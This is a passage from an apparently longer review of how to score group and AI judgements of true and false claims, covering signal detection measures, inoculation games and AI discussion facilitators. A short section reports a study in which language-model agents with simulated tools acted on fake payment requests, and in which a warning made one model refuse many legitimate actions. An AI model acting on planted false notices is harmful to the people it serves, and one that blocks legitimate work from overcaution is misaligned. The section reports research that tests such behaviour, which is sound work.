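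In this theory, every claim seems true to some degree, and people call it true if that impression is strong enough to pass a cut-off. Impressions of true claims form one bell curve, and impressions of false claims form another, lower down. If people are good at judging claims, the two curves barely overlap. If their cut-off is low, they call most claims true, including many false ones. The two measures are

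*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. About 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean, so *z*(0.84) is about 1. Similarly, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. So *d'* is the distance between the two curves, and *c* is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. A negative *c* means a leaning towards "true", and a positive *c* means a leaning towards "false".

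Suppose a group judges 20 true and 20 false claims.

| | True claims called true | False claims called true | Accuracy | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 14 | 10 | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| After a warning about misinformation | 11 | 7 | 60% | 0.51 | +0.13 |
| After a useful intervention | 15 | 6 | 72.5% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

In the first row, *H* is 0.7 and *F* is 0.5, so *d'* is 0.52 − 0 = 0.52 and *c* is −½ × 0.52 = −0.26. After the warning, the group believes three fewer false claims, a 30% drop, but also three fewer true ones. Accuracy stays at 60%, *d'* hardly changes, and the main shift is in *c*. Reporting only the 30% drop would make the warning look like an improvement. The useful intervention raises *d'* because the group accepts more true claims and fewer false ones.

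With one group's 40 verdicts, each *d'* has a standard error of about 0.4, so a rise from 0.52 to 1.20 could easily be luck. An experiment needs many groups to rule that out.

If a group calls every true claim true, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing people who work with an AI assistant. For true and false claims separately, the correction adds 0.5 to the number called true and 1 to the total. A group that judges 20 true and 20 false claims without error then has a *d'* of 3.96, but with five of each it would have only 2.77. Researchers should therefore apply the correction to every group and compare only groups that judged the same number of claims.

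Readers also need to check what a paper counts as a hit, because the choice flips the sign of *c*, though it does not change *d'*. Peh and colleagues count catching an error as a hit and accepting a true claim as a correct rejection.

A *c* of zero isn't always best. The ideal cut-off depends on how common false claims are and what each mistake costs. In the terms used here, the formula that Peh and colleagues give is

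β = (share of false claims / share of true claims) × (stakes on false claims / stakes on true claims)

where the stakes are the value of a right answer plus the cost of a wrong one, and the best *c* is the natural logarithm of β divided by *d'*. With equal numbers and equal stakes, β is 1 and the best *c* is 0. In a news feed with nine true stories for every false one, β is 1/9. A group with a *d'* of 1.2 is then most accurate at a *c* of −1.83, where it believes 99% of true stories and 89% of false ones. If believing a false story matters nine times as much as doubting a true one, the best *c* goes back to 0. Whether a shift in *c* is harmful therefore depends on where the group started and what it is judging.

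*d'* works properly only if the two bell curves are equally wide, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) point out in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. Suppose the curve for false claims has a standard deviation of 1, the curve for true claims has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the mean for true claims is one unit higher. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5 units above the mean for false claims raises *d'* from 0.83 to 1.17, even though the curves haven't moved. Ratings on a scale can help because they show how the group would have answered at several cut-offs.

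### Scoring ratings and probabilities

Suppose a group estimates the probability that each of six claims is true. It gives the three true claims 80%, 60% and 40%, and the three false claims 70%, 30% and 20%. Researchers could score these answers in at least three ways.

**AUC** ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly drawn true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly drawn false one, counting ties as half. Here the true claim has the higher rating in seven of the nine pairs, so AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots *H* against *F* at every possible cut-off.

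**Truth discernment** is the mean rating of true claims minus the mean rating of false ones. Here it is 60 − 40, or 20 points.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. The 80% on a true claim scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the 70% on a false claim scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average over all six is 0.20.

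Now suppose an AI makes the group so suspicious that it halves every rating.

| Measure | Original ratings | Halved ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Truth discernment | 20 points | 10 points |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy, calling claims at 50% or above true | 67% | 50% |

AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it is a good measure of discrimination but a poor guide to whether anyone should act on the ratings. A group that rates every true claim 20% likely to be true and every false claim 10% likely has a perfect AUC, but it would reject every claim at a 50% cut-off.

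Guay and colleagues recommend using truth discernment as the main outcome, then examining true and false claims separately, because different changes can produce the same score. Discernment rises by five points if belief in true claims rises by ten and belief in false claims by five, but also if belief in true claims falls by five and belief in false claims by ten. Guay and colleagues allow exceptions, such as a project that aims only to reduce belief in falsehoods, provided researchers state that goal before the experiment.

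Discernment can change with how people use the rating scale, even when their ability to tell true from false stays the same, and looking at the ratings of true and false news separately doesn't fix this. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) modelled people rating news from 1 to 7, keeping the bell curves for true and false news one standard deviation apart. The mean ratings of true and false news differed by 0.997 when the raters used the whole scale and by 2.180 when they mostly answered 1 or 7. AUC varied by only 0.019 across the response patterns the researchers tried.

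This is a serious problem for research on groups, because people who find that everyone agrees with them may become more confident and move their ratings toward the ends of the scale. An AI that only made members more confident could then appear to double their discernment. Discernment is still worth reporting because it is easy to understand, but the main claim about discrimination should be based on AUC.

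The Brier score is useful when a group's answers are meant as probabilities. It rewards calibration, which means that about 70% of the claims a group rates at 70% turn out to be true. But a group can be calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones. If half the claims are true, a group that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. If nine in ten are true, answering 90% every time gets a better score of 0.09, so a Brier score means little unless readers know what share of the claims are true.

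A better Brier score can come from better discrimination, better calibration or both. Averaging members' answers also improves the score. If two members give a true claim 90% and 50%, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The average of their answers, 70%, scores 0.09. A study that compares the score of the group's average answer with the members' mean score will therefore find a benefit even if the members never communicated.

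### From members' answers to a group score

Researchers can score a group by its members' mean accuracy, by its majority verdict or by whether it is unanimously right. These measures can produce quite different results. Suppose 100 groups of five judge a claim without an AI and another 100 judge it with one, and every group that isn't unanimous splits 3–2.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
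| Right consensus | 30 | 48 |
| Wrong consensus | 10 | 27 |
| No consensus, majority right | 36 | 15 |
| No consensus, majority wrong | 24 | 10 |

The share of groups that are unanimously right rises from 30% to 48%, but the share with a correct majority falls from 66% to 63%. Mean member accuracy is about 61% in both arms. An experimenter who chose the measure after seeing the data could report a large gain, a small loss or no effect.

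The share of unanimous groups that are right also falls in this example, from 75% without the AI to 64% with it. An outsider who treats a unanimous verdict as especially reliable would therefore make more mistakes.

The score to put first depends on how people will use the verdict. A newsroom that prints whatever most of its checkers think needs the score for the majority verdict. A panel that acts only when it is unanimous, and otherwise looks for more evidence, needs the full table, because disagreement harms it much less than a wrong consensus. If a right consensus earns one point, a wrong one loses three and no consensus counts as zero, the groups without the AI score 0 in total and those with it score −33. Córdova and colleagues use unanimity as an outcome in their test of an AI facilitator. Unanimity is most informative when a study also reports how often the unanimous groups were wrong.

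The table should be split again by whether the claim is true or false. Otherwise, if an AI makes everyone say "false", the total will depend on the share of claims that are false, because the group will reach a right consensus on those and a wrong consensus on the rest.

Majority voting raises a group's *d'* even without discussion. If five independent members each have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, each has a *d'* of 1.05, while their majority verdict has a *d'* of 1.96. The fair comparison for a verdict after discussion is therefore the majority of the same members' private votes beforehand, not the average member.

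Pooling all the groups in an arm can lower *d'*. Suppose two groups each have a *d'* of 1, but one is inclined to believe claims (*c* = −1) and the other to doubt them (*c* = +1). Their combined hit rate is 62% and their false-alarm rate 38%, which gives a *d'* of only 0.62. An AI that brought both groups to the same cut-off would raise the pooled *d'* to 1, although neither group had become better at telling true from false. Researchers can avoid this by calculating *d'* for each group, if each judges enough claims, or by fitting a statistical model that lets the cut-off vary between groups.

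### The dispute over inoculation games

Research on misinformation games shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The games rely on "inoculation", the idea that people who have seen how manipulation works will resist it later. In *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes producing fake news and gaining followers with tricks such as emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. The original studies mostly compared average ratings before and after play and concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation.

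Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data from five of those papers. AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the games and by 0.09 in the comparison groups, which played Tetris or nothing, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.61). Response bias moved towards "false" by 0.57 standard deviations among players and 0.16 in the comparison groups, a significant difference (*p* = 0.012). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games had mostly made people more suspicious of all news.

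A stricter cut-off can, on its own, reduce belief in false news more than belief in true news. This pattern was common, which made the original conclusion easy to reach. With *d'* fixed at 1, moving *c* from −1 to 0 lowers the false-alarm rate from 69% to 31% and the hit rate only from 93% to 69%. On an equal mix of true and false news, accuracy does rise, from 62% to 69%, but because people are more reluctant to believe news in general.

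Higham and colleagues found this pattern in another *Bad News* experiment, with seven false posts and two true ones. Average ratings fell more for the false posts, so discernment rose. The change in AUC, from 0.82 to 0.83, was not significant, but response bias shifted clearly towards "false".

The choice of items also affected the results. In the largest dataset, where 13,564 players rated only two true items and three false ones, AUC did rise, from 0.88 to 0.91. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, it rose because the true items were so obviously true that the game could hardly reduce people's belief in them, while the false ones were more ambiguous. Most of the *Bad News* tests also contained more false items than true ones, so people may have learned during the test that "false" was usually the right answer. This imbalance can't explain the shift after *Go Viral!*, which researchers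 tested with equal numbers of true and false items.

Signal detection measures can't show why players became more suspicious, because two different changes produce the same hit and false-alarm rates. Players may have demanded more evidence before calling anything true, or all news may have started to look less true to them, perhaps because genuine headlines use emotional language too.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) have since reached the opposite conclusion in a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

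The larger analysis is the better evidence on inoculation in general, since it covers far more people and more kinds of intervention, but the first critique is still useful. Both teams used signal detection theory because average ratings could not settle the question, and they disagree partly because they analysed different sets of experiments with different statistical models. Sander van der Linden worked on both the original *Bad News* studies and the larger analysis, so a reanalysis by a team with no stake in the games would be welcome.

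In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The interventions reduced false beliefs but also increased general doubt.

Training can help people spot fakes without making them less accurate on real images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on spotting AI-generated images. Overall accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%. Accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, with a wide margin of error from 0.7 to 27.7. Because there were about equal numbers of real and generated images, these figures imply a gain of roughly four points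 on the generated ones, so the analysts did not simply start answering "real" more often. Kamali and colleagues also describe earlier work in which training on artificial faces raised accuracy on the fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by five. Reporting accuracy separately for real and fake images reveals this difference.

### The same problem with language models

Researchers have started testing similar interventions on AI systems, which matters for groups of AI agents and for any AI that advises people. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate the credibility of 250 genuine items and 250 generated ones intended to mislead. Before the ratings, they added messages such as a short warning, general advice to be sceptical, or a warning with examples of generated misinformation. An unrelated message was the control. The table gives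 AUC, with the change in *c* in brackets.

| Message | Gemma-2-27B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Warning | 0.816 (+0.09) | 0.713 (+0.14) | 0.750 (+0.35) |
| Advice to be sceptical | 0.789 (0.00) | 0.672 (−0.04) | 0.821 (+1.36) |
| Warning with generated examples | 0.683 (+0.12) | 0.674 (+0.31) | 0.759 (+0.38) |
| Unrelated message | 0.679 (+0.14) | 0.671 (+0.28) | 0.710 (+0.37) |

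Gemma's response to the generated examples shows why belief in false items is a bad measure. Its average rating of the supposedly misleading items fell by 0.24 points, which would count as an improvement on that measure, but its ratings of genuine items fell by more and AUC dropped from 0.755 to 0.683. The unrelated message had almost the same effect, so the warning's content can't explain all of the change.

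Kanaan and colleagues conclude that most of the interventions shifted bias more than discrimination. AUC and *c* are on different scales, but under the bell-curve assumptions, AUC can be converted to *d'*, which is on the same scale as *c*, using *d'* = √2 × *z*(AUC). By that rough conversion, bias shifted more than discrimination in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and message that they report. It did so for five of the six messages on LLaMA, five of the six on GPT-OSS and none on Gemma. The conclusion therefore holds for only two of the three models, which suggests that testing a single model could mislead.

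A bigger problem is that an audit of 150 generated items found none that was verifiably false. The two auditors classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable and eight as misleading. In this part of the study, AUC therefore measures how well models separate generated text from genuine public information, and is a poor measure of how well they tell true claims from false ones. The results still show that the measures can diverge.

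A second experiment used notices that really were false, such as fake payment requests, each paired with a legitimate one. Five models rated a notice and then received a request to act on it, with simulated tools for paying, sending messages and so on. A warning improved the AUC of all five models' ratings. But for one model, Gemini-3.6-Flash, the warning reduced harmful actions from 29% to 7% and legitimate actions from 89% to 48%. If each action counts as a "true" verdict, *d'* fell from 1.78 to 1.43, so the model's actions became worse at separating false notices from genuine ones even though its ratings improved.

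Asking the models for a rating also made them carry out harmful requests less often, by 15 percentage points on average. People may react differently, but experimenters who collect ratings from group members could check for a similar effect by having some groups give only a verdict. They should also score the decision a group would act on, since members' ratings may not predict it.

### When there is no answer key

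These scores don't work for questions such as whether to raise taxes, because *H* and *F* require claims that are true or false. Researchers have tried substitutes, including agreement, people's ratings of how helpful an AI's contribution was, and comparison with a process they already trust.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, take the last approach. Their standard is the results of four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, covering 65 proposals on topics such as voting rules, climate policy and chatbots. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six language models. Three quarters discussed the topic of the proposals, and the rest chatted about travel.

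Across proposals, the average change of opinion after the AI conversation was positively related to the average change in the original poll, both for the political questions (*p* = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this relationship, so discussing the topic seems to be responsible for it.

In the deliberative polls, people's opinions moved closer together and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out and the partisan gap did not shrink, although the increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). Two interventions can therefore shift average opinion in the same direction but differ in how they affect the spread of opinions and the partisan gap.

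This benchmark can show that an AI moves opinions in roughly the way a respected form of discussion does, but not that the opinions are right. If citizens in a poll had picked up a false belief from their briefing material, an AI that spread the same belief would score well, and one that corrected it would score badly. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might sometimes influence people for the better by departing from the poll, and they advise investigating large differences case by case. They also warn against training models to match the benchmark. Because old polls go out of date, the researchers left out topics such as immigration. Each person talked to the AI alone, so the experiment doesn't test how an AI affects a group.

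People's own impressions are an even weaker substitute. Participants in the same experiment rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of the qualities they were asked about, which included accuracy, and rated DeepSeek V3.1 highly. Yet the six models' effects on opinions did not differ significantly overall. How accurate a conversation feels is a poor guide to how it changes someone's mind, and an even poorer guide to whether the change was an improvement.

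Researchers who study policy discussions can come closer to measuring accuracy by adding factual claims for groups to judge. For example, they can ask a group debating a carbon tax whether emissions rose last year, and score its answers with *d'*. They can also ask groups to forecast whether emissions will fall next year, and compare the forecasts using the Brier score once the outcome is known. Both methods measure whether a group got the relevant facts right, not whether it chose the right policy.

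## AI that runs the discussion without knowing the answer

An AI facilitator can help when someone in the group knows a fact that hasn't come up, or when people would spot a mistake if asked to explain their reasoning. It can't do much if nobody has the knowledge. If everyone believes that the 1896 Olympics took place in Rome and nobody has any reason to doubt it, a well-run discussion will still end with the wrong answer.

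### What the AI does during a discussion

Córdova and colleagues built a facilitator for text chats. Every ten seconds, their software checks the chat for new messages. When it finds one, GPT-5 reads the transcript and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes a message of up to 75 words. If someone has posted in the meantime, the software discards the message and starts over, because the conversation may have moved on.

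The first intervention is a summary, which scores highly when people are discussing several topics at once or asking what they have covered. The second is a nudge to a quiet member, which scores highly when someone hasn't spoken in the last eight to ten lines. The third is a challenge to early agreement. If everyone settles on an option without objection, the AI names the current favourite and argues for another option. All three score lower when the discussion has just begun or the AI has recently used the same intervention.

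Nudging matters most when a decision depends on several facts, each known to one person. If each of three such facts has a 30% chance of coming up, all three come up 2.7% of the time. If a facilitator raises each chance to 50%, all three come up 12.5% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the group still lacks at least one fact in seven out of eight discussions.

Other facilitators use simpler timing rules. Alsobay and colleagues had GPT-4o post every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it, whether or not the group needed help.

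### From DeliBot to language models

The idea of an AI that runs a discussion without knowing the answer is older than chatbots that can follow a group conversation. Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos collected the DeliData conversations about the Wason card puzzle partly to build DeliBot, a "deliberation enhancing bot" that would decide when and how to step in. They wanted it to do what some participants already did unprompted.

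*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) calls this conversational probing and defines it as "any utterance that provokes discussion, deliberation or argumentation". A probe can be used to get people talking, ask for their reasons or check which answer they are leaning towards.

DeliBot tracked a group's conversation and chose when to ask questions. According to Lee and colleagues, its developers found that groups using it reached better solutions than people working alone. That comparison can't show that the bot helped, because groups without a bot also beat individuals. *What makes you change your mind?* (2022) reports that 64% of the DeliData groups did better after discussion, with no AI involved.

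Lee and colleagues adapted the bot for their task of finding the one machine-written paragraph in a three-paragraph article, and named it DeepFakeDeLiBot. It compares the last five messages with a database of earlier conversations, retrieves the five most similar moments at which someone asked a probing question, and picks the question that a classifier predicts will help most. A small language model then rewrites the question with the right names and paragraph numbers.

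They tested the bot with 49 freelancers in 20 groups of two or three, ten with the bot and ten without.

| | Without the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy before discussion | 45.8% | 48.9% |
| Individual accuracy after discussion | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| Gain | 8.9 points | 8.6 points |
| Share of articles on which the group agreed | 85% | 95% |

The difference in accuracy after discussion was not significant (*p* = 0.48), and people in the bot groups had started about three points ahead, so on average they gained no more from talking than people in groups without the bot. The *p*-value matches a calculation that treats all 686 answers as independent, which gives a 95% interval for the difference from about −5 to +10 points. Allowing for the grouping would widen that interval, so a moderate benefit or a small harm remains possible.

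The bot led people to post more, ask one another for reasons more often and consider more options. They also agreed more often (*p* = 0.005) but were hardly more accurate. Based on the accuracy and agreement figures, a rough estimate is that groups agreed on the wrong answer for 38–41% of articles with the bot and 30–40% without it.

Lee and colleagues found that the bot often spoke after a group had settled on an answer, and that members ignored over 40% of its messages. Some groups finished so quickly that it had little chance to speak.

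A facilitator that uses a language model can respond to what people have just said instead of adapting a stored question. But its questions can give away the answer. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) describes an AI that adds "friction" to discussions, with an example based on the Wason cards. The cards show 3, U, 8 and V, and the group is about to turn over U and 8. The AI raises the possibility that an odd-numbered card has a vowel on the back, and the group adds the 3. The AI has supplied the missing step without stating the solution. To test facilitation alone, an experimenter has to keep the AI from solving the task, which is easier when the facts are invented and the AI never sees them.

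### More facts, but no better choices

Alsobay and colleagues tested an AI facilitator in an experiment with 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose a host city. The AI saw the chat but none of the information sheets. Its instructions were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons.

The AI got groups to mention 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, a significant difference. Human facilitators raised the number by 0.4 and the written reminder raised it by 1.3, but neither increase was significant.

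The AI seems to have worked mainly by drawing in people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. The AI addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Some participants said this got quiet people talking, and others felt singled out.

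Groups with the AI were nevertheless no more likely to choose the best city.

| Facilitation | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by scoring the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| Written reminder | 21% | 48% |
| Human | 30% | 47% |
| AI | 23% | 63% |

The first and last rows correspond to 22 and 16 groups out of 70, a difference of −8.6 percentage points. Its standard error is

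√(0.314 × 0.686 / 70 + 0.229 × 0.771 / 70) = 0.075

or 7.5 points. The 95% interval is −8.6 ± 1.96 × 7.5, which runs from about −23 to +6 points. The AI may have made choices worse or slightly better, but a gain of ten points is unlikely in this setting.

The second column of the table helps explain why. It shows how often the best city, Eldoron, would have won if each group had added a point for every good fact mentioned about a city and subtracted one for every bad fact. The AI raised this share only from 60% to 63%, so most of the extra facts did not change which city scored highest. The AI had encouraged groups to cover all three cities more evenly, which does not necessarily bring out the facts needed to identify the best one.

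The larger problem was that groups didn't follow the facts they had. Alsobay and colleagues estimated how the score of each city, based on the facts mentioned, was related to the group's choice between Eldoron and Myloria, the city that everyone favoured at the start:

log-odds of Eldoron over Myloria = 0.395 × Eldoron's score − 0.734 × Myloria's score

The third city's score made no significant difference, so this version leaves it out. A point for Myloria counted almost twice as much as a point for Eldoron. Suppose a group's facts give Eldoron 4 points and Myloria 3. Eldoron has more points, but the log-odds of choosing it over Myloria are 1.58 − 2.20 = −0.62, or a 35% chance. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that people gave Myloria's facts more weight, but it fits Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's finding that people often stick to their first preference even after seeing every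 fact.

Everybody arrived preferring Myloria, and the way the facts were distributed made that preference hard to change. Five of Eldoron's seven advantages were each known to only one member, so the others could hear about its good public transport, for example, from only one person. Its one drawback, high humidity, was on all five sheets. The AI had instructions to collect and organise facts but not to challenge the favourite.

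The format may have made matters worse. The AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators. The AI sent about seven messages per discussion, which added roughly 550 words to a ten-minute chat. Participants rated it better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting, and some felt rushed.

In 254 of the 281 groups, all five members named the same city when asked what their group had decided. Only about 74 groups chose the best city, so at least 180 groups, or 64%, unanimously reported a wrong decision. Members were reporting the group's choice, however, so some may have privately disagreed with it.

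### A trial in which more groups got it right

Córdova and colleagues found a more favourable result. They randomly assigned 138 groups of three to have no facilitator, a shared AI that posted to the whole group, or a separate AI for each member that messaged that member privately. A group counted as correct if all three members voted for the best job candidate.

Without an AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) were correct, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the two AI conditions. The gain for the two AI conditions combined is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 41.

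The shared AI got people to reveal more information. Groups with the shared AI mentioned, on average, 2.3 of the six ratings of the best candidate that only one member had, compared with 1.9 for groups with the private AI and 1.7 for groups with no AI. Only the difference between the shared AI and no AI was significant, on a one-sided test. Groups with the private AI instead spent less time repeating what everyone already knew.

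Both kinds of AI also increased the number of messages expressing agreement with a choice by nearly 60%, after adjusting for how much each group talked. Because a group must agree to count as successful, an AI can raise the success score either by helping people find the right candidate or by persuading dissenters to join a majority that was already right.

### How often the groups agreed on the wrong candidate

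We can use the published odds ratios to estimate how much of the gain came with more agreement in general. The odds of unanimity are the number of unanimous groups divided by the number of groups that were not. Córdova and colleagues report that these odds were 4.11 times as high with the private AI as without an AI, and 4.75 times as high with the shared AI.

With 46 groups in each condition, these ratios imply 23, 37 and 38 unanimous groups:

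- No AI: 23 / 23 = 1
- Private AI: 37 / 9 = 4.11
- Shared AI: 38 / 8 = 4.75

These counts are inferred from the odds ratios, and they also reproduce the published 95% intervals, 1.62 to 10.42 and 1.82 to 12.36. Because at least 15 of the unaided groups must have been unanimous, no other whole numbers fit the first ratio. Subtracting the unanimously right groups from all the unanimous groups gives the number that were unanimously wrong.

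| | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right (reported) | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong (inferred) | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous (inferred) | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous verdicts were therefore about as reliable with the AI as without it, but there were many more of them. The number of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 8 without the AI to 11 and 12 with it. With so few groups, that increase could be due to chance.

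More agreement alone could account for most of the headline gain. If the AI had made 37 or 38 groups unanimous without making unanimous groups more accurate, 65% of them would have been right, as in the unaided condition. That is about 24 or 25 groups, compared with the actual 26. Agreement alone could have this effect if most of the split groups already had a correct majority and the remaining member gave way.

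Despite these figures, more groups did reach a correct consensus, which is a real benefit if a committee can act only when it is unanimous. Participants also had a reason to aim for a correct consensus, since each could earn a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for the best candidate. But the benefit depends on how heavily a wrong consensus is penalized. If a right consensus earns one point, a wrong one loses one and no consensus scores zero, the three conditions score 7, 15 and 14. If a wrong consensus loses three points, they score −9, −7 and −10, and the AI's advantage nearly disappears.

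The figures are evidence against a 24-point improvement in groups' ability to identify the best candidate. The size of any improvement depends on how often the groups that weren't unanimous had a correct majority. If half of them did in every condition, majority accuracy would be 58% without an AI and about 66% with one, a gain of eight points. If three quarters did, there would be almost no gain. The published results are consistent with both possibilities, and data on majority and individual accuracy would show how much groups improved.

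Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members had good grounds for choosing the best candidate by the end. A member had grounds if that candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, counting only ratings the member had read or the group had mentioned. The table combines their categories and shows how many groups in each were unanimously right.

| Members with grounds for the right choice | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
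|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

The shared AI increased the number of groups with at least two well-informed members from 18 to 23. At the unaided groups' success rates, that change would have raised the number of correct groups from 15 to about 16. The actual number was 26, so most of the improvement came from groups choosing the right candidate more often with the same amount of information. With the private AI, fewer groups had two well-informed members, but just as many were correct.

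Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private AI may have helped people take account of information that went against their first choice. It may also have made people more willing to go along with the one member who had good reasons. This analysis can't show which explanation is right, because the numbers in each cell are small and the AI affected which groups ended up in which row.

Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups, about a quarter of the total, under rules they had set in advance. They excluded 42 of these because someone never cast a final vote. Losing that many could affect the results if one condition lost more groups than another.

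### What the facilitator knew

Neither kind of AI was given the candidates' ratings or told who was best, but both had useful information about the task. The shared AI's prompt listed which ratings each member had: mentorship and teaching for one, funding and interdisciplinary work for another, and collaborations and research coverage for the third. The AI could therefore ask about each topic by addressing the member who had that information. A human chair might know that the finance director has the budget figures, but in many discussions nobody knows who has the missing fact.

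This may have helped the shared AI draw out more private information. But it can't fully explain the gain in correct consensus, because groups with private AIs did equally well even though each AI was told only what kinds of information its own member had.

Both kinds of AI also had a template for summarizing how many exceptional ratings each candidate had. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so a complete summary would have shown them the answer. Nearly every participant in the AI conditions received at least one summary.

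Counting correctly was harder than it sounds because every member could see four of the ten ratings for each candidate. If each member reported how many exceptional ratings they could see and the group added up the totals, the group could count the same rating more than once.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member sees | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member sees | 1 | 3 | 2 |
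| Third member sees | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of the three totals | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Actual number of exceptional ratings | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Adding the totals counts the shared ratings three times, so C wins even though A is the best candidate. An AI can prevent this mistake by listing each rating by name and counting it once, and it needs to know only what people have said about the candidates. Groups with the shared AI also made 35% fewer vague statements, such as that a candidate had many strengths, after allowing for the number of messages they sent.

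Many real committees could benefit from an accurate tally, but this kind of help applies to tasks where the facts are reliable and the group knows how to combine them. Someone judging whether unauthorised immigration has risen since 2007 can't settle the question by counting the arguments on each side.

### Why the two trials disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the effects in the two trials, −9 and +24 points. The experiments differed in many ways.

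| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Preferences at the start | All favour the same wrong city | Each member's facts favour a different candidate |
| How to identify the best option | Weigh the pros and cons | Count the exceptional ratings |
| When the AI speaks | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When an intervention scores above 70 |
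| Does the AI question early agreement? | Not part of its instructions | Yes |
| Correct outcome | A majority reports the right city | All three vote for the right candidate |
| Bonus for being right | None | $1.50 each |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |

The starting preferences are probably the most important difference for studying wrong consensus. A group whose members all arrive with the same mistaken favourite can agree quickly without hearing a dissenting view. If each member favours a different option, they have to compare reasons before they can agree, and one of them is already arguing for the right answer, which makes the facilitator's job easier. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a harder version in which all the members start with the same wrong preference.

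How each task was scored also matters. Unaided groups in the hiring task were unanimous only about half the time, so an AI had plenty of room to raise the score by increasing agreement. In the city task, more agreement could hardly have raised the score, because over 90% of groups were already unanimous about what they had decided and a majority was enough to count as correct.

The stated decision rule made the hiring task easier to finish once members had shared the facts. Members of the city groups had to decide for themselves whether a confusing street layout mattered more than friendly volunteers, so their initial preferences could influence the result more.

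The newer system may have benefited from better timing. It waited for signs of trouble and dropped messages that were already out of date, which might have avoided some of the problems Lee and colleagues saw. But neither trial varied the timing alone or compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the same role. A trial could separate these explanations by using one facilitator on both tasks and varying whether members initially made the same errors or different ones.

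### Evidence about the process

Several large experiments show how facilitators affect a conversation, but they used questions with no right answer.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three as they discussed how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of its two studies, each of 225 groups tried two styles of AI facilitator and an unaided discussion. Neither style significantly increased agreement, which was already very high, but most participants preferred having an AI.

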